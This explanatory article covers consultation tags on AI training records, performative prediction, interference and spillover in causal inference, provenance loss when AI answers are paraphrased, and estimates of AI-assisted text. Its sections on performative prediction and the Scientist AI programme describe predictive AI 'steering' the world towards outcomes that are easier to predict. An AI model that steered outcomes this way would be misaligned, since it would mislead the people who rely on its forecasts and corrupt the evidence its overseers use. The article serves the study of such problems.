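# Influence of AI answers that consultation tags do not record

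## What is a consultation tag, and why would a predictive AI need one?

A consultation tag is a marker on a training record that shows whether someone consulted an AI answer in producing the recorded outcome. It is a proposed remedy for a problem with AI systems that make predictions about people. People act on the predictions, their actions change what happens, and the results become training data for the next version of the system. Without some marker, developers have little evidence for separating outcomes that would have occurred anyway from those the system helped cause.

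A tag covers only logged consultations. AI answers also influence people indirectly, through articles that repeat them, market prices and other people's decisions, and those people may never have used the AI. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. What anyone can learn about unlogged influence depends largely on the methods statisticians have for studying interference.

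*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of the loop. Some school districts in the United States use a model that predicts how likely each high-school student is to graduate. When the model gives a student a low chance, the school spends extra resources on that student, who may then graduate after all. Suppose the district trains a new model on last year's records. Each record includes a student's earlier marks and final result, but not the extra help or the forecast that led to it. The new model will learn that students with weak marks do fairly well. The school will then see fewer warnings, and it may withdraw the help that produced the good results.

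Each student here is a unit, meaning one recorded event or decision whose outcome may enter later training data. A unit has several potential outcomes, one for each pattern of consultations or released answers that might have occurred. A student might graduate if the school sees a low forecast and drop out if it sees none, but the district observes only one of these outcomes. The no-answer baseline is the set of outcomes that would have occurred if the AI had released no answers. A district that has run its model on every student for ten years has not observed that baseline during that time.

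For the school, a consultation tag would be one extra yes-or-no field recording whether staff looked at the forecast before deciding what to do about the student. The tag does not include the forecast itself, as a fuller log would. The difference matters because the best-developed results on logging assume that the analyst has the prediction as well as the outcome.

### Predictions that change their own targets

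A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off economic activity and so invalidate itself. Predictions can also fulfil themselves. For example, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

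In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when it affects the outcome. If ŷ is the published forecast and R describes how people respond to it, the outcome is y = R(ŷ). When both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ). In an invented traffic example, a service forecasts that a share ŷ of drivers will use a bypass, and the share that actually uses it is 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.5 then produces a share of exactly 0.5, so the service looks accurate. But we can't infer from that accuracy what share of drivers would have taken the bypass without a forecast, which could be 0.1 or 0.9.

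Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020. Their central concept is the distribution map, which assigns to each model the distribution of data that results once the model is in use. Retraining is then a cycle of deploying a model, collecting the data it has helped to shape, and fitting the next model to those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out conditions under which this cycle converges. The loss function (the measure of prediction error) must be strongly convex in the model's parameters and smooth in the data, and the data must not change too much when the model changes. This last condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ the strength of the convexity and β the smoothness constant.

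The cycle ends at a performatively stable model, which is the best available model for the data its own deployment generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the model. A different model might have a smaller error once deployed, but data collected at the stable point would not generally reveal this. Retraining can therefore remove the visible errors without resolving the question of influence.

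Accuracy after deployment is also an ambiguous measure because a model can reach a low error by fitting the world as it is or by moving the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering, and a score computed on post-deployment data combines the effects of both.

### How the Scientist AI programme records the effects of its answers

The Scientist AI programme aims to keep steering out of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language and is intended to have no stake in the effects of its answers. Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a broad prior belief on a fixed set of records.

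Those records come in two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said or wrote something, along with the source, venue and time. Most ordinary text falls into the second category. If a website states that the Earth is accelerating upward, the dataset records that the website stated this in a certain year, and the system has to work out how probable the claim is. Bengio and colleagues want this separation so that the system explains what people say instead of imitating them.

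The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run. The system can predict the consequences of releasing an answer, and it treats the release as an intervention, an action that can change the future but not the past. The actual consequences never return to the same run as a training signal. If they are observed later, they may enter only an enlarged dataset for a subsequent run, as ordinary observations with the usual context. If developers used errors measured after deployment to choose which version of the model to keep, they would create pressure towards versions that make the world more predictable.

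Bengio and colleagues give no rule for marking such observations as influenced. In the school example, the later dataset might hold a statement by the district, dated June, that a certain student graduated. It would include the statement's source, venue and time, but not the fact that a teacher had read the system's forecast in October, unless someone had recorded that separately. This omission matters because the scheme also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. If influenced graduations look the same as any others, the system may attribute to a student's marks an effect that came from the extra help.

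A very good reasoner could recover some of the missing information. The formal scheme has a variable for every answer the system releases, and it allows answers from an earlier run to be among the causes of records in a later dataset. The system could therefore assign a probability to the hypothesis that a forecast led to a student's extra help. Without a tag, though, it would have to infer the consultation from dates and circumstances instead of observing it.

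Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could set up toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome, so that its influence is known, and add the results to the training data. This should help the system learn how its answers affect the world, at least in similar situations. It would not label records from ordinary use.

### What logging makes possible

The case for logging predictions goes back to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022), which examines what an analyst gains from recording each prediction with its outcome. In the paper's causal diagram, a person's features X determine the prediction Ŷ, the prediction affects the outcome Y, and the features also affect the outcome directly. For example, a student's marks are related to graduation both because they reflect what the student knows and because they lead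 to a forecast that prompts extra help. The diagram assumes that predictions don't change the features themselves and that a model affects people only through the predictions it gives them.

Suppose first that an analyst with no log learns to predict outcomes from features while an old model is in use, and then a new model replaces it. Suppose also that the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction, so that α measures the strength of the influence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove bounds on the analyst's extra error, and for squared error these reduce to an exact figure, α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. With α at 0.5 and a typical difference of 0.2, the extra error is 0.01. More data from the old model will not reduce it, because the new model has changed the relation between features and outcomes.

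With a log, the analyst can try to estimate a more useful quantity, E(Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)). This is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ, whatever the model would have predicted. It stays the same when the model changes, so an analyst who knew it could work out the effects of a new model before deployment.

The log alone is not enough to determine this quantity. Most predictive models are deterministic, so the same features always produce the same prediction. Suppose the true relationship is Y = X + 0.5Ŷ and the deployed model computes Ŷ = 2X. Every recorded outcome then equals 2X. The records are equally consistent with the true relationship, with predictions having no effect (Y = 2X), and with predictions fully determining outcomes (Y = Ŷ). If the developers switch to a model that computes Ŷ = X, the outcome will be 1.5X, whereas it would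 be 2X if predictions had no effect and X if they fully determined outcomes. More records from the old model would not distinguish between these possibilities. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for deterministic predictors in general unless the analyst can add further assumptions.

A yes-or-no tag can have the same problem. If teachers open the forecast for every student with weak marks and for nobody else, the marks fully determine the tag, and the records contain no similar students who differ only in whether a teacher looked at the forecast.

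### Three conditions that restore identification

Statisticians say that data identify an effect when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions, each of which can make the effect of logged predictions identifiable.

Randomising predictions requires the fewest assumptions. If the deployed model adds noise to its output, people with identical features receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare what happens to them. The analyst can draw conclusions about a new model only if any prediction it might give a person had some chance of occurring under the old one. Laplace noise, a standard tool for protecting privacy, can take any value, so it meets this requirement for every new model. Noise within a narrow range supports conclusions only about new models that stay close to the old one. The drawback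 is that the noise affects real people. A lender that randomised its predictions would in effect assign interest rates by lot, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle to this.

An overparameterised predictor can let an analyst separate the prediction's influence from the features' direct effect without randomness. Overparameterised here means that the model computes a more complicated function of the features than the one that describes their direct effect on the outcome. Suppose that Y = aX + bŶ, and that the deployed model computes Ŷ = cX² + dX. The recorded outcomes then follow (a + bd)X + bcX². If the analyst knows that the direct effect is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. Dividing the coefficient on X² by c gives b, and subtracting bd from the coefficient on X then gives a. If c is zero, the outcomes follow a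 straight line and the analyst cannot separate a from b.

The calculation depends on what the analyst knows about the direct effect of marks on graduation. If that effect were itself a curve, the same calculation would wrongly attribute part of it to the forecast. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that overparameterised models are common in modern machine learning, but their condition concerns the function a model computes, not its size, so a huge network that has learned something close to a straight line would not help.

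When predictions are discrete, an analyst can estimate their effect from sudden jumps in the outcome. Suppose the school's model labels students "at risk" if they fall below a certain mark and "on track" otherwise. Students just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those below it get help, so a jump in the graduation rate at that point measures the effect of the label. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. To extend the result to students far from the cut-off, the analyst has to assume that the features and the prediction make separate, additive contributions to the outcome. That is a strong assumption in a school, because extra help might do a great deal for a borderline student and very little for one who has failed every course.

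### The census simulation

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on a census dataset for predicting income. The features, such as age, occupation and education, were real, but the researchers computed each outcome as a linear function of the features, plus α times the prediction to represent its influence, plus random noise. A model fitted to the original data supplied the predictions for the training records. Another model, trained on randomly shuffled labels so that its predictions would be quite different, supplied those for the test records. Using 200,000 training records, the researchers compared a learner that had the logged predictions with one that had only the features.

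When the deployed model was deterministic and linear, using the log increased the learner's error. The learner attributed the entire outcome to the prediction and learned the formula (1 + α)Ŷ, which fits the training records well but fails when the predictions come from a different model. Its error was high even when the true influence was weak. The learner without the log made smaller errors, which grew with α. Proposals to add logged answers to training data should account for this result, because the extra column does not always improve the learner's accuracy.

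The result reversed when the researchers met any one of the conditions. In separate runs, they added random noise to the predictions, gave the deployed model squared terms, and rounded its predictions to discrete values. In all three cases, the learner with the log did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment, while the learner without it fell further behind as α grew.

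In further runs, moderate amounts of data and even a small amount of noise were enough. With 5,000 records, however, the error and its variability increased as the new model moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a deployed model in small steps and learning from each.

The simulation is good evidence that the method works when the assumed equation is true. It cannot show how strongly real people respond to predictions, or whether their responses are additive, because the researchers chose both for the simulation.

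### Later work and the shortage of real logs

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a theoretical extension of this idea, a 2023 method by Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo that also learns from records of features, prediction and outcome. It applies to outcome performativity, in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. The method estimates the probability of each outcome for every combination of features and prediction. A developer can then choose, for each person, the prediction with the lowest expected loss, counting the effect of the prediction itself. With two possible outcomes, this takes only four evaluations of the loss function per person. The developer can also change the loss function later without starting again, provided that the estimates are good enough in the regions that matter for the new loss. But if a single deterministic model produced all the logged predictions,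 the records still lack the variation that the method needs.

Suitable real data are scarce. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that benchmark datasets almost never included the predictions in use when the data were collected. Four years later, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset built by deploying a series of models and recording how the world responded to each. Such a dataset would cover only the models deployed, and collecting it could be expensive or unethical. Some studies of outcome performativity use real data, including one on public schools in Wisconsin, but their datasets are not public. Most experiments in the field still take an existing dataset and add an invented response, much as the census simulation did.

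The theoretical argument for logging is therefore well developed, but it has had little practical testing. It also assumes that helping one person doesn't affect others. That may not hold in the school example, where help for one student may leave less for another. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expressly leave such spillovers out of their model.

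## What does a per-query tag assume, and what does it miss when the assumption fails?

A developer who compares tagged records with untagged ones to see what effect an AI's answers had assumes that each consultation affects only the record that carries its tag. That is hard to believe in a school where teachers talk to each other and share one tutoring budget.

### The no-interference assumption

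Suppose a district has records on n students. Let z_i equal 1 if someone consulted the AI's forecast for student i, and 0 if nobody did. Student i's outcome might depend on the whole list of consultations, so we write it as y_i(z_1, ..., z_n). Each entry can be 0 or 1, so every student has 2ⁿ potential outcomes, which is more than a billion for a class of 30.

The no-interference assumption reduces y_i(z_1, ..., z_n) to y_i(z_i). Each student then has two potential outcomes, one with a consultation and one without, and the other 29 tags don't affect either. *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2019) traces the assumption to the statistician David Cox, who stated it in 1958. Donald Rubin put it in its usual modern form in 1980, as part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA).

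Agricultural researchers used to protect the assumption by planting guard rows between plots that received different treatments, but people are harder to keep apart. *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) cites research in rural China on how information sessions about weather insurance for some rice farmers influenced whether their peers bought it. An AI answer also provides information, so the farmers are a closer parallel than the plots.

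SUTVA has a second part that also matters for tags. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012) explain in *Extending the sufficient component cause model* that the effect of a treatment on a person must not depend on who else received it, or on how that person came to receive it. They imagine a trial of cycling for weight loss in which some people ride on hills and others on the flat. The researchers record both as "cycling", but a person might lose weight from one kind of ride and not the other. In that case, the trial has no single effect of cycling to estimate for that person.

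### Wrong tags

Some tags are wrong about whether an AI answer influenced a decision. For example, a teacher who never opens the AI forecasts may hear about one from a colleague and act on it. The student's record is then tagged "no", even though the forecast shaped the decision.

In an invented case with no interference between students, students graduate at a rate of 0.60 if no forecast reaches their teacher and 0.70 if one does, by any route. Of 1,000 students, 400 have teachers who opened the forecast and are tagged "yes". The other 600 are tagged "no", but 150 of them have teachers who heard the forecast second-hand. The "yes" group graduates at a rate of 0.70 and the "no" group at 0.625, a difference of 0.075, while the true effect is 0.10. Using the "no" group as the baseline also overstates the graduation rate without a forecast by 0.025.

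Better logging can fix this. If the school asked teachers whether they had heard the forecast from anyone, it could move the 150 students into their own group, and the remaining untagged students would show the correct baseline of 0.60. Schwartz and colleagues likewise recommend recording each version of their cyclists' treatment separately. But an effect that researchers define very narrowly may not apply to much else. The school might also need several extra categories, because a colleague's remark that a student "looks shaky" is a different treatment from a printed probability of 0.35. Still, the missing information is a fact about this student's teacher that someone could in principle have recorded.

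### Correct tags that still miss influence

Now suppose the school has ten tutoring places. Teachers who have read the forecasts fill all ten with students whose forecasts were low. Another student, who would otherwise have had a place, goes without and fails. This student's teacher never saw or heard of any forecast, so the "no" on the record is correct. Logging every conversation that teacher had all year would not reveal the influence, because it came through consultations about other students.

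A complete list of everyone's consultations would show the school which of the roughly one billion possible patterns occurred in a class of 30, but not what would have happened to this student under a different one. To learn that from the records, an analyst needs a rule for which consultations matter to whom, which statisticians call an exposure mapping. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) gives an example that replaces the whole list with three numbers: the person's own treatment, how many of their neighbours received it, and how many neighbours they have. If that rule were right for the school, the analyst could compare students who had different numbers of tagged classmates. But the analyst can't get the rule from the log, and competition for tutoring places might extend well beyond a student's friends.

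Influence can also pass from one outcome to another. Bhadra and Schweinberger call it contagion when one person's treatment affects someone else's outcome by changing the first person's outcome. They distinguish this from spillover in the narrow sense, where the treatment affects the other person's outcome directly. This reference uses "spillover" for both. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends, a consultation directly adds 4 points to a student's exam score, and each point one friend gains raises the other's score by half a point. If a teacher consults the forecast for Ana and nobody consults one for Ben, Ana gains 5.33 points and Ben gains 2.67. Ben's tag is correctly "no", even though Ana's consultation raised his score. Ana's gain includes 1.33 points that came back to her through Ben.

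Bhadra and Schweinberger point out that we can't tell from outcomes at one moment, such as scores on a single exam, whether Ana affected Ben, Ben affected Ana, or something unobserved, like a good teacher they share, affected both.

### One new prediction or a new model for everyone

The same problem affects fuller logs that contain the predictions themselves. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues express it as an inequality that can hold whenever people influence each other:

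E(Y_i | X_i = x, do(f = f_new)) ≠ E(Y_i | X_i = x, do(Ŷ_i = f_new(x)))

On the left, the district replaces its model f with a new one, so every student may get a new forecast. On the right, someone changes only student i's forecast, to the value the new model would give. Student i sees the same forecast in both cases. Without interference, the two averages would be equal, and the district could work out the effect of a new model one student at a time.

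Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model in which a person's outcome is g(X_i) + αŶ_i + βG_i. Ŷ_i is the prediction for that person, and G_i is the average prediction for their neighbours, which might affect the outcome because friends compare forecasts and feel encouraged or envious. Suppose a school forecasts its students' outcomes, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. Raising one student's forecast by 0.2 raises that student's outcome by 0.10, but raising everyone's by 0.2 raises each outcome by 0.16. An experiment that changed one forecast at a time would therefore underestimate the effect of a new forecasting model by more than a third.

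They also find a case where ordinary training data do better than such an experiment. Friends often resemble each other, so a model tends to give them similar predictions. If each person's prediction equals the average of their neighbours' predictions, and the data meet one of the usual conditions for separating the effect of predictions from that of features, a learner given only the person's own prediction will assign it a weight of α + β, or 0.8. That is the right weight for forecasting a new model's effect, even without data on friendships.

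This useful result depends on friends continuing to receive matching predictions. Adding separate random noise to each student's forecast is otherwise the simplest way to identify the forecast's effect, but it breaks the match. The learner will then tend towards a weight of 0.5, because the random part of one student's forecast is unrelated to the forecasts of that student's friends. Noise added to solve one problem can therefore hide the other.

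### Direct effects, spillovers and total effects

When people influence each other, "the effect of the AI's answers" can refer to several quantities. Bhadra and Schweinberger note that the field has no universal definitions.

The direct effect on a unit is the change in its outcome when its own consultation changes and everyone else's stay the same. If z_−i is the list of everyone else's consultations, the direct effect is y_i(1; z_−i) − y_i(0; z_−i). Its size may depend on z_−i. A forecast might help a student a lot when few other teachers have read their own students' forecasts, but very little when many have and the tutoring places are taken.

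A spillover is the change in a person's outcome when other people's consultations change and that person's own stay the same. Public-health researchers often measure it by comparing untreated people at two levels of treatment coverage, as *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes. For the school, that would mean comparing students with no consultation when 10% of the other students have one and when 60% do. Fang and Forastiere describe the person whose treatment has the effect as the sender and the person whose outcome changes as the receiver. A consultation tag is attached to the sender's record, but the changed outcome is in the receiver's record.

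The total effect is the average outcome if every unit had the AI's answers minus the average outcome if none had. In symbols, it is the average over all units of y_i(1, ..., 1) − y_i(0, ..., 0). Sävje and colleagues call it the all-or-nothing effect. In the vaccine literature, however, "total effect" usually means the difference in outcome between a vaccinated person in a group with one level of coverage and an unvaccinated person in a group with a different level.

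Sävje and colleagues also propose the expected average treatment effect. To calculate it, we average the direct effect on each unit under one pattern of treatments, then average the results over all the patterns the experiment could have produced, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a teacher's reading a student's forecast raises that student's chance of graduating by 0.10 when few other teachers have read their students' forecasts and by 0.02 when most have. If the two situations are equally likely, the expected average treatment effect is 0.06. It could change as the AI became more popular, even if the AI's answers stayed the same.

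Without interference, the expected average treatment effect and the total effect both equal the ordinary average treatment effect. This may be why people who work with tags seldom need to say which one they mean. With interference, the two effects can differ greatly.

### A worked example

In an invented population of 1,000 records, the rate of good outcomes is 0.30, plus 0.05 if the record has a tag, plus 0.20 times the share of all records that have one. That share is 0.4. Tags are correct and distributed at random, so tagged and untagged records are otherwise alike.

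Untagged records have a rate of 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.38, and tagged records have a rate of 0.43. The tag contrast of 0.05 correctly measures the direct effect. But the rate would have been 0.55 if every unit had consulted the AI and 0.30 if none had, so the total effect is 0.25, five times the tag contrast.

Suppose a developer wants to train on data free of the AI's influence and keeps only the untagged records. The rate in those records is 0.38, so the developer overestimates the no-answer baseline by 0.08. Keeping the tagged records and subtracting the tag contrast from their rate also gives 0.38. The error grows with use of the AI. If the share of tagged records rose to 0.8, there would be fewer untagged records, their rate would be 0.46 and the error would be 0.16, while the tag contrast would still be 0.05.

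The average rate across all 1,000 records is 0.40, so the AI's answers have raised it by 0.10, or 100 additional good outcomes. The units' own consultations account for 20 of these (0.05 for each of the 400 tagged records), or 0.02 of the 0.10 increase. The other 80 come from spillovers, and 48 of those are in records with no tag.

We can split the 100 outcomes this way only because we know the rule. A developer who had just the records would see 0.38 and 0.43, and other rules fit those numbers equally well when the share is 0.4:

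| Rule for the outcome rate | Untagged | Tagged | No-answer baseline | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 + 0.05 if tagged + 0.20 × share | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 + 0.05 if tagged | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 0.46 + 0.05 if tagged − 0.20 × share | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.15 |

Under the last rule, each consultation helps the person who consults the AI and hurts everyone else, as might happen with a fixed number of tutoring places. The AI's answers then lower the average rate by 0.06, although the tag contrast is still positive.

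For this reason, the influence that tags reveal is not a safe minimum for the total. Researchers often made a similar assumption about COVID-19 vaccines, presenting their estimate of the deaths that vaccination had directly prevented among vaccinated people as a lower bound on all the deaths it had prevented. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated epidemic in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*. The bound held when vaccine efficacy, transmission and fatality rates all stayed constant. It could fail when transmission or fatality increased over time, because a campaign that delays infections can push some of them into a more dangerous period. Jia and colleagues advise against relying on such a bound without first checking the direction of the indirect effects, and developers who use tags should make the same check.

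### How much does the assumption matter?

Statisticians disagree about how serious a problem interference is. Sävje and colleagues quote a 2015 textbook in which Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin call causal inference "generally impossible" without some no-interference assumption. They reply that this greatly exaggerates the difficulty. They prove that, if interference is limited enough, the usual estimators from a large randomised experiment come close to the expected average treatment effect, even when nobody knows who influences whom. Studies of voter mobilisation, for example, commonly assume no interference, although voters in the same household influence each other. By this result, their estimates may still be informative if read as estimates of the expected average treatment effect.

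The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman goes further. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post, reports her view that SUTVA is "mostly not necessary" for valid causal estimates because researchers can now model spillovers directly. The post supports this view but adds that untangling spillovers is an ill-posed inverse problem, which analysts can solve using Bayesian inference with reasonable priors. The problem is ill-posed because the data alone do not determine the answer, as with the three rules in the table. The analyst's prior, or beliefs before seeing the data, must therefore favour some rules over others.

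Both replies seem right about the problems they address, but neither makes the tag contrast a measure of total influence. A developer who wants to know whether consulting the AI helps the person who does so can often tolerate some interference. But if the developer wants the no-answer baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had consulted the AI, more records won't remove the 0.08 error. A prior could narrow the range of possible baselines, but it would have to rest on outside evidence about spillovers, and there isn't much of that yet for AI answers.

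### Why influence that reaches everyone cancels

Suppose each unit's outcome is b + d + c if it has a tag and b + c if it does not, where b is the baseline, d is the direct effect, and c is the influence that reaches everyone (the missing 0.08). Subtracting the untagged average from the tagged average leaves only d, because c cancels whatever its size and whether it is good or bad. A larger dataset makes the estimate of d more precise but does not help estimate c.

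Sävje and colleagues give an extreme case, in which each unit's outcome equals the number of units treated. If a school randomly assigns consultations to exactly 40 of its 100 students, every student's outcome is 40, so the tagged and untagged students show no difference. Yet the direct effect is one, because giving a consultation to one more student, with the others unchanged, would raise that student's outcome from 40 to 41. The total effect, which compares treating every student with treating none, is 100.

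The contrast misses even the direct effect here because the number of consultations is fixed. A tagged student has 39 other students with tags, and an untagged student has 40. Comparing them therefore adds one consultation for the student and removes one from another student, and the two changes cancel exactly. This hardly matters in the worked example, where one consultation among 1,000 records changes the shared term by only 0.0002.

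The simple contrast would still fail if the number of consultations varied from year to year, because all the students within any one year would still have the same outcome. The school would have to compare a year with 40 consultations to a year with 50, and rule out everything else that had changed as an explanation for any difference in outcomes.

Influence that reaches tagged and untagged units unequally doesn't cancel out of the tag contrast, and it can be mistaken for a direct effect. Suppose there are two schools of equal size, and teachers consult the AI about every student in one and about no students in the other. A student's own consultation has no effect, but the graduation rate is 0.30 plus 0.20 times the share of students in the same school whose teachers consulted the AI. Tagged students then graduate at a rate of 0.50 and untagged students at 0.30, so the tag contrast is 0.20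 even though the direct effect on every student is zero. Sävje and colleagues warn about this kind of comparison because it varies the treatments of the people around a unit along with the unit's own.

In this case, 0.20 also happens to be the total effect, because one school's graduation rate reflects full use of the AI and the other's reflects no use. The two numbers match only while the AI's influence stays inside the first school. If a newspaper then published the AI's advice and this raised the graduation rate by 0.10 in both schools, to 0.60 and 0.40, the tag contrast would still be 0.20. But the second school's rate would no longer be the rate without the AI.

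## How does an AI answer travel once it is paraphrased or published?

When a newspaper publishes an AI's advice, schools that have never used the AI can act on it. Their records will correctly show no consultation, and probably won't contain anything else that links back to the original query. We can find where the link is lost by following a single answer from the query to a later training set.

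### From a query to a training set

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a state education agency asks an AI what share of ninth-graders who miss 10% of school days will graduate on time. The AI answers 62%. The company that runs the AI logs the question, the answer, the account and the time.

The analyst then writes a summary for the agency's website, reporting that about six in ten of these students finish school. A newspaper covers the summary under the headline "Four in ten truants will drop out, state warns". A charity cites the newspaper and asks for more attendance officers in a policy brief. A year later, a developer crawls the web for training data and collects the summary, the news story and the brief.

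The link to the query was lost when the analyst reworded the AI's answer and published the summary under the agency's name. If the analyst had pasted the answer onto the website unchanged, someone with access to the company's log could have matched the two texts. The journalist had no reason to look for a source beyond the agency. The charity accurately cites the newspaper, and the newspaper accurately cites the agency, but the citations go back no further.

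Consultation tags would not fix this problem. If the analyst disclosed the query, the summary would be tagged "yes", while the news story and the brief would correctly be tagged "no". A developer who removed every document tagged "yes" would delete the summary but keep the two documents that repeat its claim. The Scientist AI scheme's records of who said what, where and when would also be accurate, and they would also omit the AI.

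The newspaper also changed the claim. The AI predicted that 62% of students would graduate on time, and the newspaper reported the other 38% as dropouts. Some of them may still be in school. The wording is now different, so a search of the company's log for the newspaper's claim might find nothing.

### Why one-step provenance cannot restore the link

*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes a tool for tracking provenance, the record of where data came from. It addresses a related problem, in which a contributor asks a developer to remove their work from a training set. The tool computes a hash of each training record, a short code that depends on the exact text, and links it to the source document and its authors. In a test on 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, 99 came from pages that one contributor had worked on. A developer who knew only that this person's work was somewhere in the dataset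 would have had to delete all 10,000.

The tool tracks only one hop, from the raw source to the final training record, which Xue lists as a limitation. In the school case, it would correctly link a training record to the charity's brief and the brief's author, but it would not trace further back to the newspaper, the agency or the AI. Adding more hops would help only if someone had recorded that the analyst asked an AI. Xue emphasises that the tool passes on known authorship rather than discovering it.

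Rewriting can break even a single link between a record and its source, because any edit changes the record's hash. Xue tested this on a dataset by editing 10% of the records, deleting 5% and adding 5%. Matching exact hashes reconnected 85–87% of the records to their sources. Comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, reconnected another 10–13%. The rest were new or heavily rewritten, and someone would have had to track them again by hand.

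The tool achieved these good recovery rates when matching records to earlier versions of themselves in a known collection. An AI company searching its logs for answers that resemble the charity's brief would have a harder task, because many users might have asked about truancy, and two texts can make the same claim without either being the source of the other.

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces longer chains. It documents the ancestry of 15 families of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. The researchers recorded 2,778 dependencies by hand, such as one model generating training data for another, and followed some chains back nine steps. But they stopped whenever they reached a website, an AI service or another foundation model, so they would not have looked past the newspaper's website.

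Hong and colleagues also give a real example of AI output returning through training. According to the technical report for Anthropic's Claude 4, an early version of the model had inadvertently trained on made-up statements from Claude 3 and then repeated them.

Watermarks (hidden patterns in generated text) and content labels tend to weaken or disappear when people rewrite the text. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that it is still difficult to detect AI content and keep it out of training data.

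### How much published text has AI wording?

Researchers who can't trace individual answers can still estimate how much of a large body of text an AI helped to write. Most of these estimates rely on word frequencies, so they don't identify particular documents.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic to 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It projects how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if earlier trends had continued. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that AI had processed at least 5.2% of the 2024 abstracts.

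Combining words raises this figure. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. They call this a lower bound because an AI-processed abstract can contain none of the marker words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, went from a lower bound to an estimate. Let q be the share of documents that contain a marker word, p the share that would contain it if nobody used AI, r the share of AI-assisted documents that contain it, and β the share of documents that are AI-assisted. Then

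q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p)/(r − p).

Nobody can directly observe r, the share of AI-assisted documents that contain a given word. But r can't be more than 1, so β, the share of all documents that are AI-assisted, is at least (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the observed share of documents containing the word and p is the expected share. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If we use a large set of marker words, nearly every AI-assisted document will contain at least one, which brings r close to 1 and the bound close to β.

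Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to the full text of 1.19 million biomedical papers. They estimate that AI helped write at least some part of 89% of the papers from December 2025. The estimate for abstracts alone is 68%. In simulations where the true share was known, the method's estimates were always within two percentage points of it.

Both studies have to assume how people would have written without AI. People may themselves have started using words that AI uses often, which would raise p. If this had raised p for "these" to 40%, the lower bound would fall from 25% to 17%. Both teams expect this effect to be small, and Holzwarth and colleagues add that some writers now avoid such words, which pushes the estimate the other way. Word counts include both the words an AI adds when a scientist asks it to edit an abstract and the words a scientist picks up from other people's papers.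 Only the first involves a query that someone could log with a consultation tag.

In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of AI-assisted text in several kinds of documents. They calculated which blend of human writing from before ChatGPT's release and AI-assisted writing on the same subjects best matched the word frequencies in newer documents. By late 2024, the share was about 18% in US consumer complaints about financial companies, 24% in corporate press releases on one distribution service and 14% in United Nations press releases. In job advertisements from small firms, it was nearly 10% by October 2023.

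Liang and colleagues suggest reading these figures as lower bounds, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited. But the results also depend on how researchers produce the sample of AI writing, so they are not strict mathematical bounds. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of this kind estimated 18% and 35% for the same computer science abstracts.

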